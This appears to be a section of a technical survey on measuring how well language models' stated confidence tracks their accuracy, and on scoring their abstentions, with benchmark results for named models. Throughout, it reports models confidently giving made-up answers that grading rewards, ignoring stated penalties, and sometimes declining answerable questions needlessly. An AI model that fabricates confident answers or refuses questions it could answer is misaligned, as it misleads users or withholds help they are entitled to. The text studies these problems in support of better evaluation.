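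Label shift is a change in the proportions of the classes while the cases within each class stay the same. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that reweighting data by class always has this effect. Here the classes are right and wrong answers. After such a shift, even the best possible classifier needs its probabilities corrected, according to *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021). But discrimination does not change, as *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) explains, so a model's AUROC is the same before and after reweighting.

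Yang and colleagues state that their weights rely on the assumption that, at the lower accuracy, right answers would keep the same distribution of confidence, and so would wrong answers. This holds for a model that always reports 0.95, but fails for one that becomes less confident on harder questions, as a calibrated model should. They took the weights from causal inference, where researchers use them to balance groups on characteristics such as age. Correctness differs from such characteristics because it is the outcome that confidence is supposed to predict.

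The method still helps describe where a model's score comes from. A reversal shows that the more accurate model's lead depended on having more right answers. The questions both models got wrong show which model would mislead users more on those questions, though that may be a calibrated model with higher accuracy. Publishing each model's mean confidence on right and on wrong answers is simpler, because readers can use these means to work out the effect of any mix of right and wrong answers.

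The candidate-aligned comparison largely avoids the objection, because it doesn't select or reweight answers by whether they were right. If two models are perfectly calibrated on the shared pool, both get an ECE of zero. But rating another model's answers is a different task from rating one's own, so this comparison can't replace an ordinary calibration test.

### Confidence relative to the information behind the answers

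Psychologists faced a similar problem in measuring discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *The future of metacognition research* explains that AUROC changes with how well someone does the task. Someone who finds a task easy will usually have a higher AUROC than someone who finds it hard, even if both are equally good at judging their own answers.

Signal detection theory, a model of decisions made from noisy evidence, offers a correction. It applies to tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. The theory treats the evidence as a number drawn from one of two bell curves, one for each kind of sentence, and assumes that the person or model answers "positive" when the number exceeds some cut-off. The distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is

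d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of positive sentences labelled positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences labelled positive. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% give a d′ of about 2.

Confidence judgements are called "type 2" because they concern the answer rather than the sentence. An ideal observer bases its confidence on the same evidence as its answer, and is more confident the further that evidence lies from the cut-off. With a d′ of 1 and no bias towards either answer, this observer gets 69% of answers right and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.66. With a d′ of 2, those figures rise to 84% and 0.80, although the observer uses the evidence perfectly in both cases.

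Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. If a model has a d′ of 2 but its confidence has an AUROC of only 0.66, its meta-d′ is about 1. The ratio meta-d′/d′, often called the M-ratio, is then 0.5, which means that much of the information behind the answers is missing from the confidence ratings. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings reflect all of that information. The ratio can exceed 1 if the model gains further information between answering and rating its confidence.

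Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied this to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted the word "the". They rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others.

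The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model lost some of the information. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the ratio did not differ significantly between tasks, but AUROC did, rising and falling with d′. An evaluator using only AUROC might have concluded that these models judge their own answers better on some tasks than on others. Mistral-Medium-2508 on the speech-or-writing task also had a higher ratio but a lower AUROC than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the positive-or-negative task.

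*Measuring metacognitive performance* reports that the ratio still depends somewhat on task performance, and that it varies a good deal when the same person retakes the test, unless the number of trials is unusually large. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, people who tended to give higher confidence ratings also got higher ratios, with a low to medium effect. The ratio's dependence on performance and confidence matters for language models because they differ widely in accuracy and often report high confidence. The standard method also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, which may not hold.

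A more serious problem is that most questions put to language models don't have two possible answers. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) originally calculated the ratio for open questions by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two kinds of case. But d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence and correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 whatever the model does. The small remaining differences closely followed the relative widths of the two curves (rank correlation 0.95). The ratio that Dai and Wang used to compare confidence scales may have the same weakness, because their questions were not limited to two answers. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) also cites M-ratios for TriviaQA, whose questions are open.

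Cacioli replaced the ratio with a measure from information theory:

share of uncertainty removed = I(correctness; confidence)/H(correctness)

H is the entropy of correctness, which measures the uncertainty about whether an answer is right. I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. The result is 0 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if knowing it is always enough for determining whether the answer is right. For the twenty-question example, it is 0.02. With so few questions, uninformative confidence would score about 0.08 on average, so the estimate needs a correction for chance.

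Cacioli used token probabilities to measure the confidence of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, the share ranged from 0.15 for Gemma 2, the most accurate, to 0.30 for the base version of Llama 3, the least accurate. The rank correlation between the share and accuracy was −0.80. This is weak evidence of a trade-off, because only four models were tested and the correlation was zero on a second dataset.

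An earlier version of the study reported a perfect negative correlation on TriviaQA, but its grading program often missed correct answers inside longer sentences, including 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. After Cacioli corrected the grading, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13 points and its confidence went from the most informative of the four models' to the third most informative. A grader that misses more correct answers from wordy models can therefore distort both the accuracy an evaluator wants to control for and the confidence measure.

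### Hard and easy questions

A model's calibration also depends on how hard the questions are. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, which they call the hard–easy effect. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in a preregistered study of 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Overall, mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law-school admission test, where their average score was 58.6%, but mostly underconfident on school science questions and reading comprehension.

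These tests differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also created LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. A model receives a person's sex and current age, predicts their age at death, and gives the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the true probability for each prediction from US government life tables. For predictions within one year, mean confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For predictions within 20 years, mean confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

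LifeEval also happens to solve much of the accuracy problem. Even the best possible guesses would be right only 56.8% of the time on average, and ten of the 11 models came within four points of that. Their differences in calibration therefore can't come from differences in accuracy:

| Model | Score (%) | Mean confidence (%) | ECE | Hard–easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8 | 53.4 | 0.025 | 0.09 |
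| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4 | 57.2 | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0 | 49.8 | 0.063 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 59.8 | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.3 | 63.7 | 0.124 | 0.78 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0 | 79.8 | 0.267 | 1.00 |

The slope is the rise in overconfidence as difficulty goes from 0 to 1, where difficulty is 1 minus the probability that the best possible guess is right. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as much as accuracy does, and a slope near 1 means confidence hardly changes with difficulty. The average slope was 0.17 for the five reasoning models and 0.73 for the other six. The reasoning models may have done better for other reasons, such as being newer or larger.

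The slope also shows when reweighting is reasonable. Claude Haiku 3's confidence barely changes when the task gets harder, which is roughly what Yang and colleagues assume. DeepSeek-R1's confidence does change, so reweighting on a task like this would make the model look overconfident at accuracies where it is not.

Part of the hard–easy effect can be a statistical artefact. Suppose half the questions on a test have a 50% chance of a right answer and half have a 90% chance, but nothing in a question shows which kind it is. A model that reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated on the whole test. An evaluator who knows which questions are hard will still find it overconfident by 20 percentage points on those and underconfident by 20 points on the rest.

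Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and Pouget (2014), in *Relation between Belief and Performance in Perceptual Decision Making*, prove the more general point that even an ideal decision-maker's confidence generally doesn't match its accuracy at each level of difficulty, because the experimenter knows the level and the decision-maker doesn't. They suggest that people and animals could show the effect because they expect a different mix of easy and hard tasks from the one the experimenter chose. *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* reproduces the effect with a model that averages over all the possible stimuli.

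This explanation doesn't work well for LifeEval, because the prompt states how close the guess has to be. Michael and colleagues instead attribute the effect to noise, since confidence that only loosely follows accuracy will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Confidence also can't go below 0, so random errors around a true probability of 9.6% are mostly upward. Even if the effect is noise, it misleads a user who relies on a stated 34% when the true probability is under 10%, and the reasoning models' results show that much of the error is avoidable.

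LifeEval is a single, unusual task, and models may have seen the life tables in training. After preregistration, the researchers also changed its scoring from counting right and wrong guesses to using the true probabilities. On the other tests, they kept only questions that every model answered in a readable form, which left 86 of the 230 logic problems.

The choice of questions can also create overconfidence. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* describes research in which people's overconfidence often shrank or disappeared when researchers drew questions at random from a natural setting instead of favoring tricky ones. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), all 12 models had a larger confidence–accuracy gap on a hard set of questions than on a standard one. The gaps ranged from −0.03 to 0.41 on the standard set and from 0.20 to 0.63 on the hard one. A calibration ranking therefore applies only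 to the test's mix of questions, and evaluators should publish the gap at each difficulty level.

Difficulty levels also let an evaluator compare models at equal accuracy without reweighting. If one model gets 60% of the medium questions right and another gets 60% of the hard ones right, the evaluator can compare their confidence on those two sets. The levels have to be based on something other than the tested models' answers, such as human examinees' results. Otherwise, selecting questions by those answers could make a calibrated model look overconfident, as may have happened on Humanity's Last Exam.

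## Scoring abstentions

A model that may decline has to pick the right questions to decline, and the forced-answer pass shows whether it did. Suppose the model from the twenty-question example declines whenever its confidence is below 0.5 and keeps its other answers. Crossing its choices with the results of the forced-answer pass gives this table:

| | Forced answer right | Forced answer wrong | Total |
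|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 11 | 5 | 16 |
| Declined | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 13 | 7 | 20 |

The two right answers the model withheld are needless abstentions, and the five wrong answers it gave are missed abstentions. The usual measures all come from these cells:

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Answered / all questions | 16/20 = 80% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | Right answers given / answered | 11/16 = 69% |
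| Needless abstention rate | Right answers withheld / all right forced answers | 2/13 = 15% |
| Missed abstention rate | Wrong answers given / all wrong forced answers | 5/7 = 71% |

The error rate on answered questions, 31% here, is also called selective risk. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) aim to minimize selective risk at a controlled level of coverage. Without a condition on coverage, a model could reach zero risk by answering only one question on which its confidence was high.

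A model that abstains often can look cautious even if it declines questions nearly at random. If the example model declined twelve random questions, on average it would give 2.8 wrong answers instead of 7, but it would also withhold 7.8 of its 13 right answers, and its accuracy on the questions it answered would still be 65%. Random abstention withholds the same share of right answers as of wrong ones on average, so the evaluator should compare these two shares.

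In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o withheld 63% of its wrong answers but also 53% of its right ones, so it chose which answers to withhold only slightly better than at random. GPT-5 mini did this much better on SimpleQA. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran it once with no mention of scoring and once with an instruction that abstaining earns nothing, which works much like a forced-answer pass. It declined 63.2% of the questions in the first run and 1.5% in the second. Based on a comparison of the two runs, it withheld about 73% of its wrong answers and 27% of its right ones, though some answers may have changed between runs.

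Abstaining also affects calibration measures, because it changes which answers they include. In the twenty-question example, the confidence–accuracy gap is 0.07 on all twenty answers and 0.14 on the sixteen that remain. The gap grows even though the model's reported confidence in each answer is the same, because the model was underconfident on the four declined answers, which had offset some of its overconfidence on the others. ECE falls slightly, from 0.15 to 0.14.

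Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, warns against comparing the calibration of models with different coverage, because answering only when confident will by itself make a model look better calibrated. As the example shows, it can also make a model look worse. Measuring calibration on the forced-answer pass avoids the problem.

### When answering pays

Whether five missed abstentions are worse than two needless ones depends on the cost of a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

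p − (1 − p)L

If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores 0, answering is better than abstaining when its expected score, p − L(1 − p), is positive, where p is the probability of being correct. This happens when p is above the threshold t = L/(1 + L). Solving for the penalty gives L = t/(1 − t), so thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. This is Chow's rule with the penalties written as points.

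An evaluator can get the same effect without negative scores by giving 1 point for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting t from these scores and dividing by 1 − t turns them into the scores above, so both versions rank models in the same order. Ravikumar points out that any three rewards reduce to a single threshold, as long as abstaining earns less than a right answer and no less than a wrong one:

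t = (abstention − wrong)/(right − wrong)

An exam that gives 4 points for a right answer, 1 for a blank and 0 for a wrong answer therefore has a threshold of 0.25.

Some benchmarks' scoring rules imply a confidence threshold for answering without stating it. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asks for three facts about a person or thing and gives one point for each correct fact, or one point for abstaining. A model that is sure it has the right person and 40% sure of each fact can expect 1.2 points from answering, so it should answer even though most of its facts will probably be wrong.

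For the twenty-question example, the average scores per question are:

| Threshold | Penalty | Always answers | Follows its own confidence | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.40 | −0.10 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.75, a model that follows its confidence answers only the ten questions on which it reports 0.9 confidence. It gets seven right and three wrong, so it scores (7 − 9)/20 = −0.10. It applies the rule perfectly but loses points because its answers at 0.9 are right only 70% of the time. If its reported confidence had matched its accuracy, it would have declined every question and scored 0.

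Withholding an answer raises the score by L points if the answer was wrong and lowers it by 1 point if it was right. At a threshold of 0.5, L is 1, so declining the four answers at 0.3 doesn't change the score, because two are right and two are wrong. GPT-4o withheld 229 wrong answers and 337 right ones, so its abstentions raised its score only for penalties above 1.47, or thresholds above about 0.6.

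The average score can also be written as

coverage × (accuracy on answered questions − t)/(1 − t)

A model beats the always-abstain baseline exactly when its accuracy on the questions it answers is above the threshold. If two models are both below the threshold, the one that answers fewer questions can score higher even if its answers are less accurate.

This happens when Ravikumar applies penalties to published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024. Five of them are shown here, with scores in points per 100 questions:

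| Model | Attempted (%) | Right (% of all questions) | Right (% of attempted) | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 90.8 | 42.7 | 47.0 | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 99.0 | 38.2 | 38.6 | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.0 | 28.9 | 44.5 | −7.2 | −43.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 25.0 | 5.7 | 22.8 | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 24.7 | 5.1 | 20.6 | −14.5 | −34.1 |

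All eight models do worse than always abstaining. GPT-4o is second on accuracy but sixth at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.67, Claude 3 Sonnet comes first because it attempts so few questions, although only 23% of its attempted answers are right, compared with 47% for o1-preview. A ranking of negative scores is therefore weak evidence of which model judges its own knowledge best, and a results table should include the always-abstain baseline so that readers can see when models score below it.

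*AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge that Jackson and colleagues published in 2025, uses a fixed threshold of 0.5. Its index is based on

(right answers − wrong answers)/all questions

By this formula, the model that declines the four questions in the example scores (11 − 5)/20 = 0.30. According to Ravikumar, only three of the 36 models in the original results scored above zero, so the other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

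Newer models can do better under this rule, at least on SimpleQA. When Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models in February 2026 without mentioning a penalty, their scores ranged from 0.02 for Grok 4 to 0.43 for Gemini 3 Pro. With a penalty of 3, all four would score below zero on the same answers, with Gemini 3 Pro at about −0.13.

Penalties also magnify the effect of faulty reference answers. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. If each of these errors caused a right answer to count as wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 0.94 without a penalty, but only 0.35 at a threshold of 0.9. At that threshold, each faulty question would lower the model's total by 10 points instead of 1.

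### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scoring helps explain why language models keep making things up. A revised version appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

They prove that abstaining is never the best reply under such grading, whatever the model believes. If a question has N possible answers and at least one is right, the answers' probabilities of being right add up to at least 1, so the best guess has a probability of at least 1/N. Its expected score is therefore above zero, while an abstention always scores zero. For example, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday at random is right about once in 365 tries. In the twenty-question example, abstaining on the four questions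 where the model is least confident lowers the score under this grading from 0.65 to 0.55.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. In WildBench, a language model grades replies on a ten-point scale. An unhelpful reply gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" may still score lower than a partly invented answer.

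On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5 mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. o4-mini is more accurate, but it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. Even a small penalty for wrong answers reverses the order, since GPT-5 mini scores better at any threshold above about 0.08.

The paper also explains why models are uncertain about so much. Language models first learn to predict text. They can pick up regularities such as spelling from many examples, but a birthday follows no pattern, so a model can learn it only from text that mentions it. In a simplified mathematical setting, Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated model will make false statements about such facts at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, at least about 20% of the model's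 statements about birthdays will be false. Later training could teach the model to abstain on these questions, but a developer who selects models by accuracy would prefer a version that guesses.

The proof shows only which reply gets the highest expected score. Grading causes guessing only if developers choose or train models to do well on these benchmarks. This is plausible, since developers publish the scores when they release a model, but Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much the grading affects models' behavior.

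One objection is that developers have already improved abstention without any change to the main benchmarks. OpenAI released GPT-5 mini, for example, even though it declined most SimpleQA questions and was less accurate than an older model. Ravikumar replies that training for honesty helps when a model can detect its own uncertainty, but may not help when the model is confident in a wrong answer. He calls this a conjecture that needs testing. The evidence so far suggests that accuracy grading is one of several influences on models, and that developers can at least partly overcome it.

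OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, argues that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. This responds to another objection, that guessing will stop mattering as accuracy approaches 100%. The summary also argues that made-up answers are avoidable, since a model can always abstain.

No single penalty suits every use, because some errors do more harm than others. An invented weight limit for an elevator is more dangerous than an invented expansion of an acronym. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the prompt, so that the model knows how many points a wrong answer loses. They concede that ordinary users rarely do this, which makes a test without a stated penalty closer to real use. Scoring the same answers at several thresholds doesn't require changing the prompt, and it lets readers choose the result that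 fits how harmful a wrong answer would be in their own use.

Adding a calibration measure to an accuracy benchmark, as Humanity's Last Exam does, doesn't remove the reward for guessing. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model has no calibration error if it always answers wrongly and always reports 0% confidence. Such a model would still give users false answers, and some users would ignore the 0% confidence ratings.

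Rewarding abstention can also create problems. Ravikumar gives the example of a model that declines more medical questions in Swahili than in English. This is appropriate if the model knows less in Swahili, but not if the questions are equally difficult for it in both languages. The overall abstention rate can't distinguish these cases, so he recommends publishing abstention rates and accuracy on answered questions for each group, with questions matched for difficulty. The needless abstention rate for each language would measure the problem more directly, but calculating it requires a forced-answer pass.

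### Averaging over every threshold

A score at one threshold depends only on which side of that threshold each confidence report falls. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) averages over all thresholds instead. It assumes a user whose threshold t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The user accepts an answer if the model's reported confidence s is at least t, and otherwise ignores it. The Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) is this user's average score with a penalty of t/(1 − t).

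A right answer earns 1 at every threshold up to s and nothing above it, which averages to s. A wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) at every threshold up to s, so its average score is

−∫₀ˢ t/(1 − t) dt = s + ln(1 − s)

This is −0.19 at a confidence of 0.5, −1.40 at 0.9 and −3.62 at 0.99, and it has no lower limit as confidence approaches 1.

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score is

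ps + (1 − p)(s + ln(1 − s)) = s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s)

The slope of this expression is (p − s)/(1 − s), which is positive when s is below p and negative when s is above p. The score is highest at s = p, so BAS is a proper scoring rule. Reporting a value above p leads the user to accept the answer at some thresholds where accepting it loses points on average, and reporting a value below p leads the user to ignore the answer at some thresholds where accepting it would gain points.

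The calculation for the twenty-question example is:

| Confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 × 0.90 = 6.30 | 3 × −1.40 = −4.21 | 2.09 |
| 0.7 | 4 × 0.70 = 2.80 | 2 × −0.50 = −1.01 | 1.79 |
| 0.3 | 2 × 0.30 = 0.60 | 2 × −0.06 = −0.11 | 0.49 |

The sums total 4.37, and dividing by 20 gives a BAS of 0.22. The model would have scored 0.29 by reporting the observed accuracies of 0.70, 0.67 and 0.50, and 0.28 by always reporting 0.65. If it had reported 0.99 instead of 0.9 on its ten most confident answers, its BAS would have been −0.08, which is worse for the user than ignoring the model.

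BAS is sensitive to confident errors because it includes extreme thresholds. The penalty for a wrong answer is 99 at a threshold of 0.99 and 999 at 0.999. A wrong answer at a confidence of 1 would make the score infinitely negative, so Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 0.9999, where a wrong answer scores −8.2. The same answer would score −3.6 with a cap of 0.99. Results for models that often report 100% confidence therefore depend heavily on the cap, as they do with log loss.

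An evaluator can also give some thresholds more weight than others. Truthful reporting remains optimal as long as every range of thresholds has some weight. With the weight 2(1 − t), which favors low thresholds, the average score equals accuracy minus the Brier score. The Brier score therefore also measures how well confidence helps someone decide whether to accept an answer, although Wu and colleagues describe only BAS as derived from decisions in their comparison of metrics.

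They tested twelve models on SimpleQA, on medical exam questions from MedQA, and on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Each model had to give an answer and a confidence number together. The results for six of them were:

| Model | SimpleQA accuracy (%) | SimpleQA BAS | MedQA accuracy (%) | MedQA BAS | AIME accuracy (%) | AIME BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.9 | −0.48 | 92.1 | 0.76 | 66.7 | 0.45 |
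| GPT-4o | 21.4 | −1.30 | 91.3 | 0.70 | 11.7 | −5.06 |
| Mistral Medium | 20.2 | −1.26 | 84.8 | 0.57 | 30.0 | −1.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4 | −2.97 | 84.0 | 0.57 | 8.3 | −3.81 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 12.0 | −0.66 | 91.0 | 0.74 | 75.0 | 0.57 |
| Phi-4 | 8.5 | −3.63 | 80.8 | 0.39 | 15.0 | −6.52 |

Elsewhere the paper gives a score of −1.11 for GPT-4o on SimpleQA. All twelve models scored below zero on SimpleQA and above zero on MedQA. On SimpleQA, a user with a random threshold would have done better ignoring any of these models than relying on its stated confidence.

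The positive scores on MedQA mostly reflect high accuracy. A model that got 91.3% right and reported 0.913 every time would have a BAS of 0.70, the same as GPT-4o's. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.76, slightly more than the 0.72 it would have got by always reporting its own accuracy. Comparing a model's BAS with this constant-report score shows how much the model gains by varying its confidence between questions.

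BAS can separate models that look alike on other measures. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had nearly the same ECE (0.681 and 0.688) and AURC (0.75 and 0.74), but Llama's BAS was much lower because more of its wrong answers had confidence close to 1. Wu and colleagues found that BAS and log loss were highly correlated across models and datasets, so BAS adds less if an evaluator already reports log loss. The two can differ when a model is underconfident. If a model gets one of two questions right, reporting 0.999 for both answers gives the same log loss as reporting 0.001 for both, but BAS is −2.45 in the first case and just above zero in the second.

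Asking Llama 3.3 for three candidate answers with probabilities, and keeping the most probable one, raised its SimpleQA score from −2.97 to −0.25. Correcting its confidence with isotonic regression, fitted on 1,000 other questions, raised the score to 0.02. But Llama would also score about 0.02 if it gave every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. The four other models that Wu and colleagues corrected also ended up close to the score they would get from a constant confidence. The correction removed the harm from overconfidence, but the corrected confidence was barely useful for choosing between answers.

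BAS scores the decisions implied by a model's confidence reports, not the model's own abstentions. In the twenty-question example, BAS is 0.22 whether the model declines the four answers with confidence 0.3 or the ten with confidence 0.9. To measure how well the model itself chooses when to abstain, an evaluator needs the free pass and a score at one or more stated thresholds.

### Questions that nobody can answer

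A model may decline a question because it doesn't know the answer, or because nobody could answer it with the information and tools the model has. Ravikumar's example of the second kind is asking for the current time in a particular village when the model has no clock or search tool. The forced-answer pass shows whether the model abstained needlessly on a question about an obscure fact. If the question is unanswerable, any definite answer is unjustified, so the pass can show how confident the model is but not whether it should have answered.

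An evaluator can score abstention on unanswerable questions with two shares:

recall = unanswerable questions declined / all unanswerable questions

precision = unanswerable questions declined / all questions declined

A model that declines everything has perfect recall, so the test also needs answerable questions. A model can have low precision without being too cautious, because some of the answerable questions it declines are ones it would have got wrong. Suppose an evaluator adds five unanswerable questions to the twenty-question example, and the model declines four of them, along with the four questions it had answered with 0.3 confidence. Recall is 4/5 = 80% and precision is 4/8 = 50%. The model would have got two of the four answerable questions wrong, so only two of its eight abstentions were needless.

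*AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), combines 20 datasets to test whether models abstain when they should. According to Wu and colleagues, some of its questions have missing details, false premises, outdated information or no objective answer. Ravikumar reports as its main finding that training models to reason made their abstention 24% worse on average, even in subjects the training covered. The average comes from only two pairs of models, so it shows that reasoning training can have this effect, but not that it usually does.

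This result can be consistent with LifeEval, where reasoning models adjusted their confidence to difficulty better than other models did. Every LifeEval question states exactly what the model has to predict, whereas many AbstentionBench questions require it to detect that something is missing or false. A model could be good at estimating its chance of being right but still fail to detect that a question has no answer. Evaluators should therefore score answerable and unanswerable questions separately.

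The argument that grading rewards guessing also doesn't apply to every test with unanswerable questions. Kalai and colleagues mention a social bias benchmark in which the model reads about a Christian and a Muslim fleeing a bombing and must choose who probably planted the bomb. The correct option is that the answer is unknown, so ordinary accuracy grading rewards the model for choosing it.

Refusals for safety reasons also need a separate label. A model that declines to explain how to make a weapon may be able to answer correctly. Counting the refusal as a needless abstention would penalize the model for following its safety rules, and counting it as a correct abstention would credit the model with detecting a gap in its knowledge that may not exist.

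## Testing whether decisions follow a changed scoring rule

A single run in which the model is free to abstain shows how often it does so, but not whether the scoring rule affected its decisions. An evaluator can test this by asking the same questions several times and changing only the threshold or penalty stated in the prompt. The model should abstain more often as the threshold or penalty rises, because fewer answers are worth giving. Its confidence in the same answer should stay the same, because the scoring rule doesn't affect how likely that answer is to be right.

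If the model from the twenty-question example followed its own confidence exactly, its abstentions would rise like this:

| Stated threshold | Equivalent penalty | Answers it gives | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Those at 0.9 and 0.7 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 3 | Those at 0.9 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 19 | None | 100% |

A model complies with a stated threshold if it answers exactly when its estimated probability of being correct exceeds that threshold. It can comply even if the estimate is inaccurate.

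The confidence reports should again come from the forced-answer pass, because when Kumaran and colleagues stated a threshold in the prompt, GPT-4o's token probabilities already reflected its decision to answer or abstain.

### Policy consistency, regret and monotonicity

Policy consistency is the share of questions on which the model answers or declines as the stated rule requires, given its own confidence. Suppose the example model declines only the four questions on which its confidence is 0.3, whatever the threshold. Its policy consistency is 20/20 = 1 at a threshold of 0.5, 14/20 = 0.70 at 0.75 and 4/20 = 0.20 at 0.95.

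Normalized regret also takes into account how far each wrong decision was from being right. With confidence c and threshold t, it is

|c − t| if the decision breaks the rule, and 0 otherwise

averaged over all questions. At a threshold of 0.75, the example model wrongly answers six questions at 0.7, so its regret is (6 × 0.05)/20 = 0.015. At 0.95 it is (10 × 0.05 + 6 × 0.25)/20 = 0.10. Dividing by 1 − t gives the expected loss in points per question, which is 0.06 at the lower threshold and 2 at the higher one.

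Both measures use the model's reported confidence without checking whether it is accurate. A model that reports 0.99 every time and answers everything has perfect consistency and no regret at any threshold up to 0.99, even if half its answers are wrong. Low consistency is also hard to interpret, because the model may base its decisions on something more accurate than the confidence it reports.

The monotonicity check doesn't need confidence reports. If confidence stays the same, a model that declines a question at one threshold must also decline it at every higher one, and the evaluator counts the questions that break this rule. Suppose the example model declines the four questions with 0.3 confidence when the threshold is 0.5. At a threshold of 0.75, it declines ten questions, including only two of those four. Its abstention rate rises from 20% to 50%, exactly as it should, but two of the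 twenty questions fail the check.

Passing the check doesn't prove that a model follows the scoring rule, since a model that answers everything at every threshold also passes. Some failures may be random if the model samples its replies. Running the same prompt twice shows how many failures to expect by chance.

### Larger penalties, same decisions

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, measured the policy consistency and normalized regret of ten models in a test they call RiskEval. They told each model in the prompt that a right answer earned 1 point, "ABSTAIN" earned 0 and a wrong answer incurred a penalty. They varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 points, which moves the confidence threshold for answering from 0.09 to 0.99. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

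The models almost never abstained, even at high penalties. Their stated confidence and its calibration also stayed nearly constant, so a change in confidence doesn't explain the result. The table gives averages for six of the models on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more, where the threshold is at least 0.91:

| Model | Mean confidence | Policy consistency | Normalized regret | Score from own decisions | Score with the threshold applied outside the model |
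|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.368 | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.159 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.174 | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.117 | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.084 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.025 | −0.79 | −0.37 |

Each score is the points per question divided by one plus the penalty, so that large penalties don't dominate the average. GPT-5 nano's mean confidence was far below the threshold, but only 19% of its decisions were consistent with its confidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest consistency of the ten models but still scored badly, because it was often confident enough to justify answering questions that it got wrong.

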